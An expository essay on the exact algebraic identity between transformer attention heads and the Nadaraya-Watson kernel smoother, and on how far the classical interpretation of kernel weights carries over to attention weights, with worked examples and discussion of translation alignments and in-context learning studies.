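# Exact identity of computation and transfer of interpretation: attention as a kernel smoother

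## The kernel smoother, the attention layer and the identity between them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses attention to move information from one position in a text to another. At each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can draw on, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In 1964, the statisticians E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey S. Watson independently proposed predicting an unknown quantity by a weighted average of observed ones, and an attention layer uses exactly the same formula.

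The weights nevertheless seem to mean different things in the two places. In the statistical method, a weight is how much an observation counts towards the prediction. In transformers, experimenters since 2019 have often found that attention weights fail to show which inputs a model's prediction depends on. This is odd, because the two calculations always give the same answer. The interpretation may come with the formula, and the experimenters may have expected it to show more than it does. Or only the mathematics may carry over, or the interpretation may carry over under conditions that need checking in each case. The choice among these answers depends on exactly what is identical to what.

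### The smoother

Suppose a forester has measured the ages x₁, …, xₙ and the heights y₁, …, yₙ of some trees, and wants to guess the height of a new tree of age x. The crudest method is to find the measured tree closest in age and report its height. Averaging over the k closest trees uses more of the data, but it counts the nearest of them no more than the farthest. Nadaraya and Watson let every observation contribute, in proportion to how similar its input is to the new one:

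ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The kernel K takes a pair of inputs and returns a non-negative score. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives weights that add up to one, so the prediction is a weighted average of the observed responses and cannot fall outside their range.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the inputs and σ, the bandwidth, sets how fast the score falls with distance. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example with two observations, a response of 10 at input 2 and 20 at input 5, and with 2σ² set to 1. For a new input of 4, the squared distances are 4 and 1, the kernel scores are e⁻⁴ and e⁻¹, and the shares are about 0.05 and 0.95. The prediction is about 19.5.

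The prediction depends heavily on the bandwidth. In the same chapter's example of 40 noisy points scattered around a known curve, a bandwidth of 0.1 fits the noise in individual points, a bandwidth of 2 flattens the prediction towards the overall mean, and a bandwidth of 0.5 follows the curve well except near its ends. If the number of data points grows without limit and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate, the prediction converges, under regularity conditions, to the true average response at x. Statisticians call the formula an estimator because it estimates this quantity, which exists independently of the formula.

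### The attention layer

A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The original design adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The basic unit of attention is the head, which contains three matrices learned in training. Multiplying a position's vector by each of these matrices gives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v.

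To produce its output at one position, the head takes that position's query and forms the dot product with every available key. It divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores on a similar scale whatever the size of the vectors. Then it applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

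The attention weight of position i is αᵢ, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, z = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. In models that generate text, a mask limits the sum to the current position and those before it.

Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, explain the mechanism with the sentence "Harvey played with Jonny on the swings before he went home". A head that resolves pronouns should give "Harvey" a large weight when it computes the output for "he". It need not give "he" a large weight when it computes the output for "Harvey", and may put more weight on "played" instead. This asymmetry is possible because attention uses separate matrices for queries and keys.

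A head's output goes through much more computation before the model makes a prediction. Each layer runs several heads in parallel (twelve in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 64 numbers in each key). For each position, the layer stacks the heads' outputs into one vector, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the product to the position's existing vector, which is therefore a running sum that every layer adds to. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result to the sum. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors along the way. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these updated vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

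### Matching the symbols

The correspondence runs as follows.

| Nadaraya-Watson smoother | Attention head |
|---|---|
| new input x | query q |
| observed inputs xᵢ | keys kᵢ |
| observed responses yᵢ | values vᵢ |
| kernel K(x, xᵢ) | exp(q·kᵢ/√d) |
| share K(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) | attention weight αᵢ |
| prediction ŷ(x) | head output z |

The identity follows from writing K(q, kᵢ) for exp(q·kᵢ/√d). The head's output is then Σᵢ K(q, kᵢ)vᵢ / Σⱼ K(q, kⱼ), which is the 1964 kernel smoother formula in different notation. The identity is exact because both procedures return the same output for any queries, keys and values, without approximations or limits. It still holds when the values are vectors rather than the single numbers of the textbook response, because the formula applies to each entry separately. It also holds under masking, which only removes some observations from the sums.

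Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, put the identity in a general form. Their definition of attention leaves three components open: a non-negative kernel, a function that produces the values, and a "set filtering function" that returns the positions a query may draw on. The original transformer uses the exponential of the scaled dot product as the kernel. Later variants change these components to bring in word order differently or restrict the visible positions, so Tsai and colleagues could sort the designs of the time by which component each had changed.

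The algebra establishes only the formula for the average inside one head. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) goes further, stating as a proposition that the output of a head is "algebraically identical" to the Nadaraya-Watson estimator of E[Y | X = x], the mean response at x. For the average to estimate a mean response, the values would have to be responses observed together with the inputs. In the proposition's own set-up, they are projections of the inputs xᵢ, and the observed responses yᵢ never enter the head.

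Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, shows that treating an attention head as an estimator requires assumptions about where its vectors came from, which are not part of the softmax formula. Chedid assumes that one of the available positions is the hidden source of the query, that the query is that source's key plus Gaussian noise, and that each value is the mean of the information its source supplies. With a suitable prior over the sources, the attention weights are then the probabilities of the sources given the query, and the output is the best estimate of the supplied information under squared error.

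Even then, the estimate is of the supplied information, not the next token. Chedid illustrates the gap with two equally weighted values, −1 and 1, and a later step that squares its input. Averaging before squaring, as a transformer does, gives 0, while squaring before averaging gives 1. The smoother's average is its prediction, but a transformer uses a head's average in further computation, most of it non-linear.

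### Which smoother it is

Many accounts describe attention as Gaussian kernel regression. That is true under a condition, which appears as soon as one expands the squared distance between a query and a key:

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k

Solving for q·k, dividing by √d and exponentiating gives

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(‖q‖²/2√d) × exp(‖k‖²/2√d) × exp(−‖q − k‖²/2√d)

The last factor is a Gaussian kernel with σ² = √d. The factor in ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so it cancels when the head divides by the sum over keys. The factor exp(‖k‖²/2√d) varies between keys, so it does not cancel in general. A head's attention weights are therefore proportional to Gaussian weights multiplied by a factor that grows with key length, and they reduce to plain Gaussian weights only when all the keys have the same length.

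The length bonus can reverse the ranking of two keys. Take d = 2, a query (1, 0), and two keys, (1, 0) and (3, 0). The Gaussian kernel gives about 80 per cent of the weight to the short key, which coincides with the query, and about 20 per cent to the long one. Attention gives exactly the reverse, because the Gaussian factor is about 4 times larger for the short key but the length bonus is about 17 times larger for the long one. Craig and Tibshirani make the general point that Gaussian weights depend only on distance, while under attention vectors of large norm can dominate.

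Writers who derive attention from the Gaussian kernel handle the length factor by assuming that all keys have equal or roughly equal length. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) assumes unit length, which it describes as common in practical implementations. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) does the same "for clarity". An earlier version of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) cites layer normalisation, the rescaling step inside a transformer, as a reason to expect key lengths to be roughly constant. This reasoning works if normalisation is the last operation applied to a key. In the standard layout, normalisation comes before multiplication by the key matrix, which can stretch some directions more than others and so turn vectors of equal length into keys of unequal length. Some newer designs normalise the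 keys after that multiplication, which makes roughly constant key lengths more likely.

Measurements give reason not to take equal key lengths for granted. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) recorded the keys in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, while it generated 128 tokens from a short technical prompt. Key lengths varied widely within layers, and the median length rose substantially with depth. This is one model on one prompt, and the reported spread pools all the heads of a layer, whereas the condition concerns the keys of a single head, so the measurement does not show how far any particular head departs from a Gaussian smoother.

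Adding one fixed vector to every key changes the key lengths but not the attention weights, because it shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) uses this property to recentre the keys. A head therefore also matches a Gaussian smoother when its keys lie on a sphere around a point other than the origin, provided the query is shifted to match.

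Chedid keeps the Gaussian interpretation for keys of any length by treating the extra factor, exp(‖k‖²/2√d), as proportional to a prior probability. Before any query arrives, a position with a longer key is more likely to be the source. The mathematics is sound, and the prior is uniform when the keys have equal lengths. But the prior takes this form because it reproduces the attention formula. Believing that it describes a trained model would require separate grounds for thinking that positions with longer keys are more likely to be the source.

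Even a simple term like bandwidth can be mistranslated between kernel smoothing and attention. Since √d takes the place of σ² in the Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth is d^(1/4), as Santos and colleagues work out. For keys of 64 numbers, that is about 2.8. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* instead calls 1/√d the bandwidth and infers that a larger d makes the kernel sharper. With the vectors held fixed, a larger d actually makes the kernel less sharp, because dividing the scores by a larger number brings them closer together and evens out the weights.

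### Neither symmetric nor positive definite

The word "kernel" has a stricter sense in machine learning, which attention does not meet. In that sense a kernel must be symmetric, so that K(u, v) = K(v, u), and positive semi-definite, meaning that the matrix of its scores for any finite set of points has no negative eigenvalues. Such a kernel behaves like a dot product in some larger space, and much of the theory of kernel methods depends on this. In a footnote, Tsai and colleagues say that they allow kernels with neither property, and they describe the transformer's as an "asymmetric exponential kernel". Santos and colleagues also warn against confusing smoothing kernels with positive-definite ones.

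As a function of two vectors in the same space, exp(u·v/√d) is symmetric and positive definite. A head, however, applies its query matrix to one token and its key matrix to the other, so the score as a function of the two tokens is generally neither symmetric nor positive definite. The Nadaraya-Watson formula still applies, because it requires only non-negative scores with a positive sum. But theorems about positive-definite kernels do not apply to a head merely because its output is a kernel average.

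A further requirement, often left unstated, is that the kernel should be largest when its two arguments are equal. The statistician Cosma Shalizi states it in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), then offers exp(u·v) as a possible kernel. That kernel doesn't meet the requirement in general, because for a fixed u the score keeps growing as v gets longer in the direction of u, as in the example of the two keys above. It does meet the requirement if all vectors have the same length, which is the same condition the Gaussian derivation led to.

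### How little membership says

The kernel smoother formula is also very general. Dive into Deep Learning points out that any strictly positive kernel gives softmax attention, with log K as the score. Likewise, any rule that assigns positive shares to a set of observations is a kernel smoother, with the share itself as the kernel. This includes the plain mean, where K equals 1 everywhere, and even a rule that gives the most weight to the observations least like the new one. Calling attention a kernel smoother, with nothing added, therefore means only that it takes an average with positive weights, which is already clear from the softmax.

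Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that gives many positions a weight of exactly zero, with a cut-off that depends on all the scores together. Santos and colleagues also write it in the Nadaraya-Watson form, for keys and queries of unit length, by using the Epanechnikov kernel (a truncated parabola) and letting the bandwidth depend on the scores. This is useful for designing new attention rules, but because the form fits so many rules, we learn little about what a rule's weights mean from the fact that it fits.

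The particular kernel does carry information. In standard attention the score of a pair depends on that pair alone, so the ratio between two positions' weights stays the same whatever other positions are present. The kernel is also learned, which Craig and Tibshirani stress as a difference from the classical method with a Gaussian kernel. The Gaussian kernel measures similarity by distance between inputs and ignores the response, whereas training shapes the comparison in an attention head to improve the model's predictions.

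Tsai and colleagues tested how much the choice of kernel matters. They trained transformers on German-English translation and on predicting Wikipedia text, changing only the kernel applied to the tokens' content. They ran each version both with separate query and key matrices and with a single shared matrix, which makes the kernel symmetric. They measured translation with BLEU (higher is better) and text prediction with perplexity (lower is better).

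| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared matrix | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (plain dot product) | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

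Tsai and colleagues suggest that the linear kernel failed because its scores can be negative, which a smoother does not allow. Among the others, the exponential and Gaussian kernels performed about equally well, and symmetry made almost no difference. On these tasks, a transformer could therefore do without the extra weight for long keys and the asymmetry with little or no loss in performance. Each figure comes from the best of five training runs, so the smaller gaps are not evidence of a real difference. Each row describes a separately trained model, so equal scores don't show that the weights inside those models mean the same thing.

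### Who noticed, and what to call it

Tsai and colleagues posted their paper on the identity in August 2019. Shalizi reached the same result in March 2023 before he knew of their paper, and later credited it as apparently the first published statement. The connection had already appeared in *Attention in Deep Learning*, a tutorial that Smola and Zhang gave earlier in 2019 at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its outline began with the "Watson Nadaraya Estimator" and moved from there to attention.

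To his irritation, Shalizi could follow the mathematics of the original transformer paper but, after several readings, still couldn't see what "attention" was supposed to do. A set of lecture notes then let him recognise it as kernel smoothing, a method statisticians had used for decades. He calls the name "at best a joke" for two reasons. Human attention is selective, but this calculation gives some weight to every available vector. The weights also depend on the similarity between one vector and the others, while what a person attends to depends on their current state. He counts the word among the "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's phrase for naming part of a program after the mental ability one hopes it has.

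The complaint about selectivity is right about softmax, which never returns an exact zero, though a weight can be too small to matter and rules such as sparsemax do return zeros. The complaint about state is weaker, because in every layer after the first, the query comes from a vector that already reflects the surrounding text, so the same word can produce different queries in different sentences. Neither point addresses the broader worry that calling a number an "attention weight" gives readers an interpretation of it before they have seen any evidence.

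Shalizi does not think the identity belittles the technology. He notes that many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years, and none of them achieved anything like the results of modern language models. He finds it humbling that a key step turned out to be an old tool, and asks what else people have missed about tools they thought they understood. He also argues that the data do not uniquely determine the matrices an attention head learns, which affects how much anyone can infer from them.

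His preferred name has connotations too. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) introduces attention to economists as a "data-dependent, learnable kernel smoother", and remarks that the transformer's "magic" is less mysterious when seen this way. Economists who learn about attention this way already know what a weight in a kernel smoother means, and they will be inclined to read an attention weight the same way.

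## What a kernel weight means, and the case for reading attention the same way

A statistician who says that a kernel weight is how much an observation counts towards the prediction could mean how close the observation is to the new input, what share of the average it receives, or how far the prediction moves if the observation's response changes. These tend to rise and fall together in ordinary smoothing problems, so the ambiguity does little harm there. It matters more with attention, where one of these meanings can hold without the others.

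### Closeness, share and sensitivity

Closeness is the kernel score K(x, xᵢ), which depends only on the new input and one observation. The weight wᵢ is that score divided by the total of all the scores, so it also depends on every other observation. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, a weight reflects how many similar observations are available as well as how similar each one is. If the forester has measured a single tree of the new tree's age and all the others are much older, that tree gets nearly all the weight. If there are ten trees of that age, each gets about a tenth, even though each is just as close as the single tree was.

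An observation can also receive a large share of the weight without being close to the new input. The earlier example had two observations, with a response of 10 at input 2 and 20 at input 5. If the new input moves from 4 to 20, the kernel scores fall to e⁻³²⁴ and e⁻²²⁵, both practically zero. But the second is so much larger than the first that the observation at 5 receives a weight within about 10⁻⁴³ of 1. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell this prediction, made far outside the data, from one made right next to an observation.

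Sensitivity comes closest to what people usually mean by "counts towards". Since ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, and the weights depend only on the inputs, the derivative of the prediction with respect to one response is simply that observation's weight:

∂ŷ/∂yᵢ = wᵢ

The prediction is linear in the responses, so this holds for changes of any size. If the forester re-measures a tree with weight 0.2 and finds it 5 metres taller than recorded, the prediction rises by exactly 1 metre.

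Weights can be read the same way in methods other than kernel smoothing. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University group kernel smoothers with nearest-neighbour averages, splines and ordinary linear regression as "linear smoothers", because each predicts with a weighted sum of observed responses. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, stated the interpretation for linear regression: the weight of one response in one fitted value is its "leverage or influence" on that value, whatever the response is. Kernel weights are never negative, so raising a response never lowers a prediction, but regression weights can be negative. In Hoaglin and Welsch's data on the strength of ten wooden beams, beam 4 has a weight of −0.274 in the fitted value for beam 1, so a stronger beam 4 would lower beam 1's fitted value.

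The sensitivities also determine how much measurement error gets into the prediction. If the errors in the responses are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², the prediction has variance σ² Σᵢ wᵢ². Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.54σ², compared with 0.33σ² for three equal weights. If one weight is very large, the prediction is therefore about as unreliable as that single measurement.

All of this concerns changes to the response, with the input held fixed. An error in a tree's recorded age works differently, because it alters the weights. For a Gaussian kernel with a single input, the prediction changes with xᵢ at the rate

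∂ŷ/∂xᵢ = wᵢ (yᵢ − ŷ)(x − xᵢ)/σ²

This rate is zero for an observation exactly at the new input, where the kernel score is highest. So even in the forester's problem, the weight measures sensitivity to one kind of change but not another.

### What happens when an observation is removed

People who ask whether an input was important often have something more drastic in mind than a small change. They want to know what the prediction would have been without it. For a kernel smoother the answer takes a few lines of algebra. Removing observation i leaves the other kernel scores as they were, so the remaining weights keep their proportions and only need to add up to one again. Each wⱼ becomes wⱼ/(1 − wᵢ), as *Bandwidth selection*, a section of an online statistics text, sets out. Writing ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ for the prediction without observation i,

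ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = (ŷ − wᵢyᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ)

and subtracting this from ŷ gives

ŷ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ) / (1 − wᵢ)

How much deleting an observation changes the prediction depends on both its weight and how far its response lies from the prediction. Suppose the forester has three trees that are 10, 10 and 40 metres tall, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The prediction is 7 + 2 + 4 = 13 metres.

| Tree | Weight | Height (m) | Prediction without it (m) | Effect of including it (m) |
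|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 10 | 20 | −7 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 13.75 | −0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | +3 |

Tree C has half the weight of tree B but four times the effect. If all three trees had been 10 metres tall, the weights would have been the same, but removing any one tree would have changed nothing.

The formula is equivalent to ŷ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎), so an observation's effect is its weight times the gap between its response and the prediction made without it. Because the heights span 30 metres, tree B could have shifted the prediction by at most 6 metres and tree C by at most 3. Tree C shifted it by the full 3 metres, while tree B's effect was far below its limit. If the range of the responses is known, a tiny weight rules out a large effect, but an observation with a large weight may still have little effect.

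Hoaglin and Welsch recognized this in linear regression, where deleting a case changes its own fitted value by an amount of the same form, with the case's residual in place of yᵢ − ŷ. Beams 1 and 3 have almost identical weights in their own fitted values, 0.418 and 0.417. Deleting beam 1 shifts its fitted strength by about 0.32, but deleting beam 3 shifts its own by only about 0.03, because beam 3's strength is almost exactly what a fit to the other beams predicts. Beam 4 has the largest weight, 0.604, but deleting it has a smaller effect than deleting beam 1. Hoaglin and Welsch advise analysts to examine weights and residuals separately, since neither alone is enough to identify a troublesome observation.

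In the classical reading, a kernel weight does not measure what would happen without the observation. A kernel weight can also fail to predict the effect of a deletion, so if an attention weight fails to predict the effect of deleting a word, that alone does not distinguish attention from kernel smoothing. The right comparison for the deletion effect is the deletion formula or the derivative.

### When the classical reading is sound

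The reading is safe in the forester's problem for four reasons. The heights are observed and do not depend on the weights, each height belongs to one identifiable tree, the heights are in the same units as the prediction, and the average is the final output.

Without the first of these, the derivative is no longer the weight. Some robust methods give less weight to trees with surprising heights, and then a change in one height alters the weights as well:

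∂ŷ/∂yᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ yⱼ ∂wⱼ/∂yᵢ

A mild version of this occurs when statisticians choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, as they often do. They predict each response from all the others and pick the bandwidth with the smallest error. (As *Bandwidth selection* explains, the best bandwidth would always be zero if each observation could help to predict itself.) The responses then affect the bandwidth and through it the weights, so ∂ŷ/∂yᵢ = wᵢ is exact only once the bandwidth is fixed. It would also be a problem if the heights depended on the weights, because nobody could then vary a weight while holding the heights constant, and the weight would not be a share of anything given in advance.

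Suppose next that an assistant has smoothed the records, so that the entry for tree A is the average of trees A and C. The weights on the entries are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but tree C now contributes through two entries, with a total weight of 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45, and tree A's weight falls to 0.35. Tree C has the smallest listed weight but the most influence on the result. We can't detect this from the list of weights, because the average is still computed correctly and the mistake is to treat the weight on an entry as the weight on a single tree.

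Units matter because a sensitivity compares a change in the prediction with a change in a response. With a weight of 0.1, raising a response by one metre raises the prediction by a tenth of a metre. If one height were in feet and another in metres, equal weights would no longer mean equal influence. If the responses were on a scale with no known relation to height, a weight of 0.1 could not be interpreted in metres.

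The last condition can fail once the average is used in a further step. Suppose the forester fells every tree with a predicted height above 12 metres, which includes the new tree at 13. Without tree A the prediction is 20 metres, and without tree B it is 13.75, so the forester still fells the new tree. Without tree C, which has the smallest weight, the prediction is 10 and the forester leaves the tree standing. A smooth calculation, unlike a threshold, preserves the order of the weights for small changes in the responses. If the forester converts the predicted height ŷ into a volume of timber, g(ŷ), the derivative with respect to each response is g′(ŷ)wᵢ.

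### What a head inherits from the formula

Some mathematics supports the classical reading. An attention head's output is z = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, so changing the value vᵢ by a vector δ, with the weights held fixed, changes the output by exactly αᵢδ. Removing position i from the average changes it by αᵢ(z − vᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ), by the same algebra as for the trees. Both results hold for every head in every transformer. The share, the sensitivity and the deletion formula therefore carry over in full as statements about value vectors and the output of one head.

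Let L be any number that the model computes later, such as the probability of a particular next word. To first order, a small change δ to the value vᵢ changes L, through the average z, by αᵢ(∇L · δ), where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to z. This holds even if the later layers are non-linear. The gradient is the same for every position, so the same small change has a larger effect on L by this route when it is made to a value with a larger attention weight, unless ∇L · δ is zero.

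Attention weights inherit part of the interpretation of kernel weights, though their critics sometimes write as if they inherited none. The inherited part concerns how equal small changes to value vectors affect a head's output. People inspect attention maps to learn how words affect predictions, and the word at a position can also affect the prediction by other routes. Extending the interpretation from values and head outputs to words and predictions requires the conditions about identifiable cases and final outputs, and the algebra establishes neither.

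Teaching materials tend to skip this step. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) introduces attention through the Nadaraya-Watson formula, describes each kernel weight as the "relevance" of a training instance to the query, and then presents attention as a generalisation in which the weighting function is also learned. The word "relevance" fits the kernel smoother because somebody chose the kernel to express a view about which instances are relevant. When the kernel is learned instead, calling its weights "relevance" is a hypothesis about what the model has learned.

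### Translation weights and word alignments

The best-known evidence for that hypothesis is older than the transformer. Earlier neural translation systems compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it, and their quality fell as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a separate vector, called an annotation, for each source word. Before the system produces a French word, a small network scores every English annotation against the system's current state. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the system uses the weighted average of the annotations to choose the word. In kernel smoother terms, the exponentiated score is the kernel, and the annotations are both the keys and the values.

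Bahdanau and colleagues from the start described each weight as the probability that a French word is a translation of a given English word, and as the "importance" of the English word's annotation in generating the output. Nothing in the training forced either interpretation to be true. The system learned from pairs of sentences that were not marked to show which words corresponded.

They then plotted the weights for four sentences as greyscale grids, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. They chose one sentence arbitrarily and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. Where the order differs, the weight fell on the English words that matched the French in meaning. For example, the system translated "European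 Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". It put its weight on "Area" while producing "zone", skipping two words, and then worked backwards through the phrase.

Another of the four contained "the man", which the system translated as "l'homme". A translator can't choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" without looking at the next word, and the system put weight on both "the" and "man" when it produced "l'". The weights match a dependence that French grammar requires, so they seem to show more than a dictionary correspondence.

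These pictures persuaded people for good reason. A bilingual reader can check the weights against independent knowledge of which words translate which, and the two could easily have failed to match. The system also translated much better than the version with a single fixed vector, scoring 26.75 BLEU against 17.82 on the 3,003 test sentences when both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Its quality did not fall off on sentences of 50 words or more.

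The scores are evidence that the system benefits from the average, but they don't show that any individual weight means what it seems to. The alignment evidence consists of four grids judged by eye. The annotations also don't meet the condition about identifiable cases. Two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and the other backwards, build each annotation, so it contains information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on nearby words. The annotation of "the" may already include the information that "man" comes next. The system might therefore have been able to produce "l'" with all its weight on "the", so the weight it put on "man" doesn't prove that the information came from there.

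The grids show alignment, a form of closeness. The heavily weighted English words are the ones that correspond to the French word. Whether the output would have changed without them is a separate question, which experimenters began to test systematically in 2019. Bahdanau and colleagues moved from alignment to effect on the output without comment when they wrote that the grids let us see which positions the system "considered more important".

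Heat maps of this kind became a common way to present attention models, and soon the kernel smoother was plotted the same way. Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Pooling* generates 50 noisy points from a known curve, computes the weights of a Gaussian kernel smoother at 50 new inputs, and plots them as a grid. With both sets of inputs sorted, a bright band runs along the diagonal. The grid looks much like the translation grids, but its band follows from the smoother's formula, which gives closer inputs more weight, whereas the band in the translation system was an empirical finding.

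The same chapter then multiplies the distance by a single number learned in training. The band in the heat map becomes narrower and the fitted curve becomes less smooth, as the model fits the noise. This is a change in bandwidth, but someone who saw only the second heat map might think the model had become more certain about which observations matter.

### Examples in a prompt as observations

The forester's conditions come much closer to holding with in-context learning in language models. A user puts a few solved examples into a prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and adds a new review, which the model often labels correctly without any change to its parameters. The labels in the prompt are given in advance, each belongs to one review, and the prediction is itself a label. If the model predicts by averaging the labels, with more weight on the examples most like the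 new review, it is acting as a kernel smoother over recognisable observations.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2023), in *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*, argue that it does roughly this. In both their theory and their experiments, they represent each label yᵢ as a vector e(yᵢ) with a 1 in that label's position and 0 everywhere else, so a weighted average of these vectors gives each label its share of the total weight.

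The theory concerns an idealised predictor. It assumes that text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step, and that the predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly to everything in the prompt. For n examples and m possible labels, Han and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor's label probabilities differ from those of a kernel regression by at most

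√((1/n) ln(4m/δ)) + η²ε_θ + a term that shrinks exponentially with n

The exponential term vanishes if the examples distinguish the intended task clearly enough from other tasks. The square root shrinks more slowly, and halving it takes four times as many examples. The middle term does not shrink with more examples. It arises because the kernel uses statistics of the model's training text instead of those of the task in the prompt, and it is small only when the two sets of statistics are similar.

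Unlike the exact identity between a head and the smoother, this result is a limit. It holds only approximately, for many examples, with some remaining error. It also describes a perfect Bayesian reasoner in an invented world rather than a transformer. The kernel differs too, because the regression in the proof divides by n rather than by the sum of the scores, and its scores are inner products, which can be negative. Han and colleagues connect this regression to attention by analogy, with keys standing for the information about each example and values for its label. The theorem makes it plausible that a good language model would do kernel regression, but experiments must test whether a trained model does it with its attention weights.

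The main experiments used GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers of 16 heads. The test was simple. For each of the 448 heads in turn, Han and colleagues took the largest attention weight that fell anywhere within an example, used it as that example's kernel weight aᵢ, and predicted the label with the largest share in

Σᵢ aᵢ e(yᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢ

They then checked how often this reconstruction agreed with the model's own label. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, a few heads in neighbouring middle layers did very well. The best head matched the model's label 89.2 per cent of the time and the true label 86.4 per cent.

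They repeated the exercise on five more tasks. The table gives percentages. The second column uses the best head for each task, the third uses the one head that did best on average, and the last two compare the model's accuracy with that of the best head's reconstruction.

| Task | Match with model, best head for task | Match with model, one head for all | Model's accuracy | Best head's accuracy |
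|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 83.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Hateful tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 62.8 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 |

On film reviews, a single head's weights and a list of labels are enough to recover most of the decisions of a model with six billion parameters. Ordinary textual similarity can't do this. When Han and colleagues took the kernel from two standard sentence encoders instead, accuracy on SST-2 was 50.3 and 52.3 per cent, close to chance. The attention weights evidently contain information more specific to the task.

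Other figures need more caution. In the 2023 version, the running text and the tables label the SST-2 figure of 86.4 per cent differently, one as agreement with the true label and the other as agreement with the model. The MNLI figures cannot all be correct unless they come from different heads or different test cases. If the head's reconstruction is right 97.4 per cent of the time and the model 38.3 per cent, the two can agree on at most 40.9 per cent of cases: the 38.3 per cent where the model is right, plus the 2.6 per cent where the head is wrong. The reported agreement is 62.8 per cent.

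On the tweets, the model is barely better than chance, and a match of about 75 per cent is harder to interpret. A model that answers "not offensive" most of the time will agree with any reconstruction that does the same, whatever the weights on individual examples. Han and colleagues do not compare their match rates with such a baseline. They also picked the best of 448 heads. On the film reviews, the match is much too high to result from that search, but it supports the kernel interpretation only for a few heads in the middle of the model.

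The reconstruction also differs from the identity in a subtler way. A head averages its own value vectors using all its weights, including those on the first few tokens of the prompt, which received a great deal of attention in GPT-J. The reconstruction takes one weight per example, discards the rest and averages the labels. It is a new kernel smoother that the experimenters built from parts of the head, and its success is a finding about this model rather than a consequence of the softmax formula. The finding concerns only agreement between predictions, because Han and colleagues did not alter the weights to see whether the model's label would change too.

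They looked inside the model for signs that the parts play the right roles. Averaged over many prompts, attention was concentrated on the label tokens, the beginning of the prompt, and the end of the new review. Linear regressions could recover an example's label from the value vectors near the position with the most attention, and could recover from the key vectors what the model would have predicted for that example by itself. This matches the pairing of keys with inputs and values with responses. The regressions show that the information is present in those vectors, but not that the model uses it.

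They also asked what kind of similarity the attention weights reflect. They ran the model on each example and each new review separately, then took the dot product of the two sets of predicted probabilities. This "prediction similarity" did not correlate highly with attention, but the correlation was strongest in roughly the same heads that reconstructed the model's labels well. Those heads seem to give more weight to examples for which the model predicts the same continuation as for the new review, whether or not the wording is similar.

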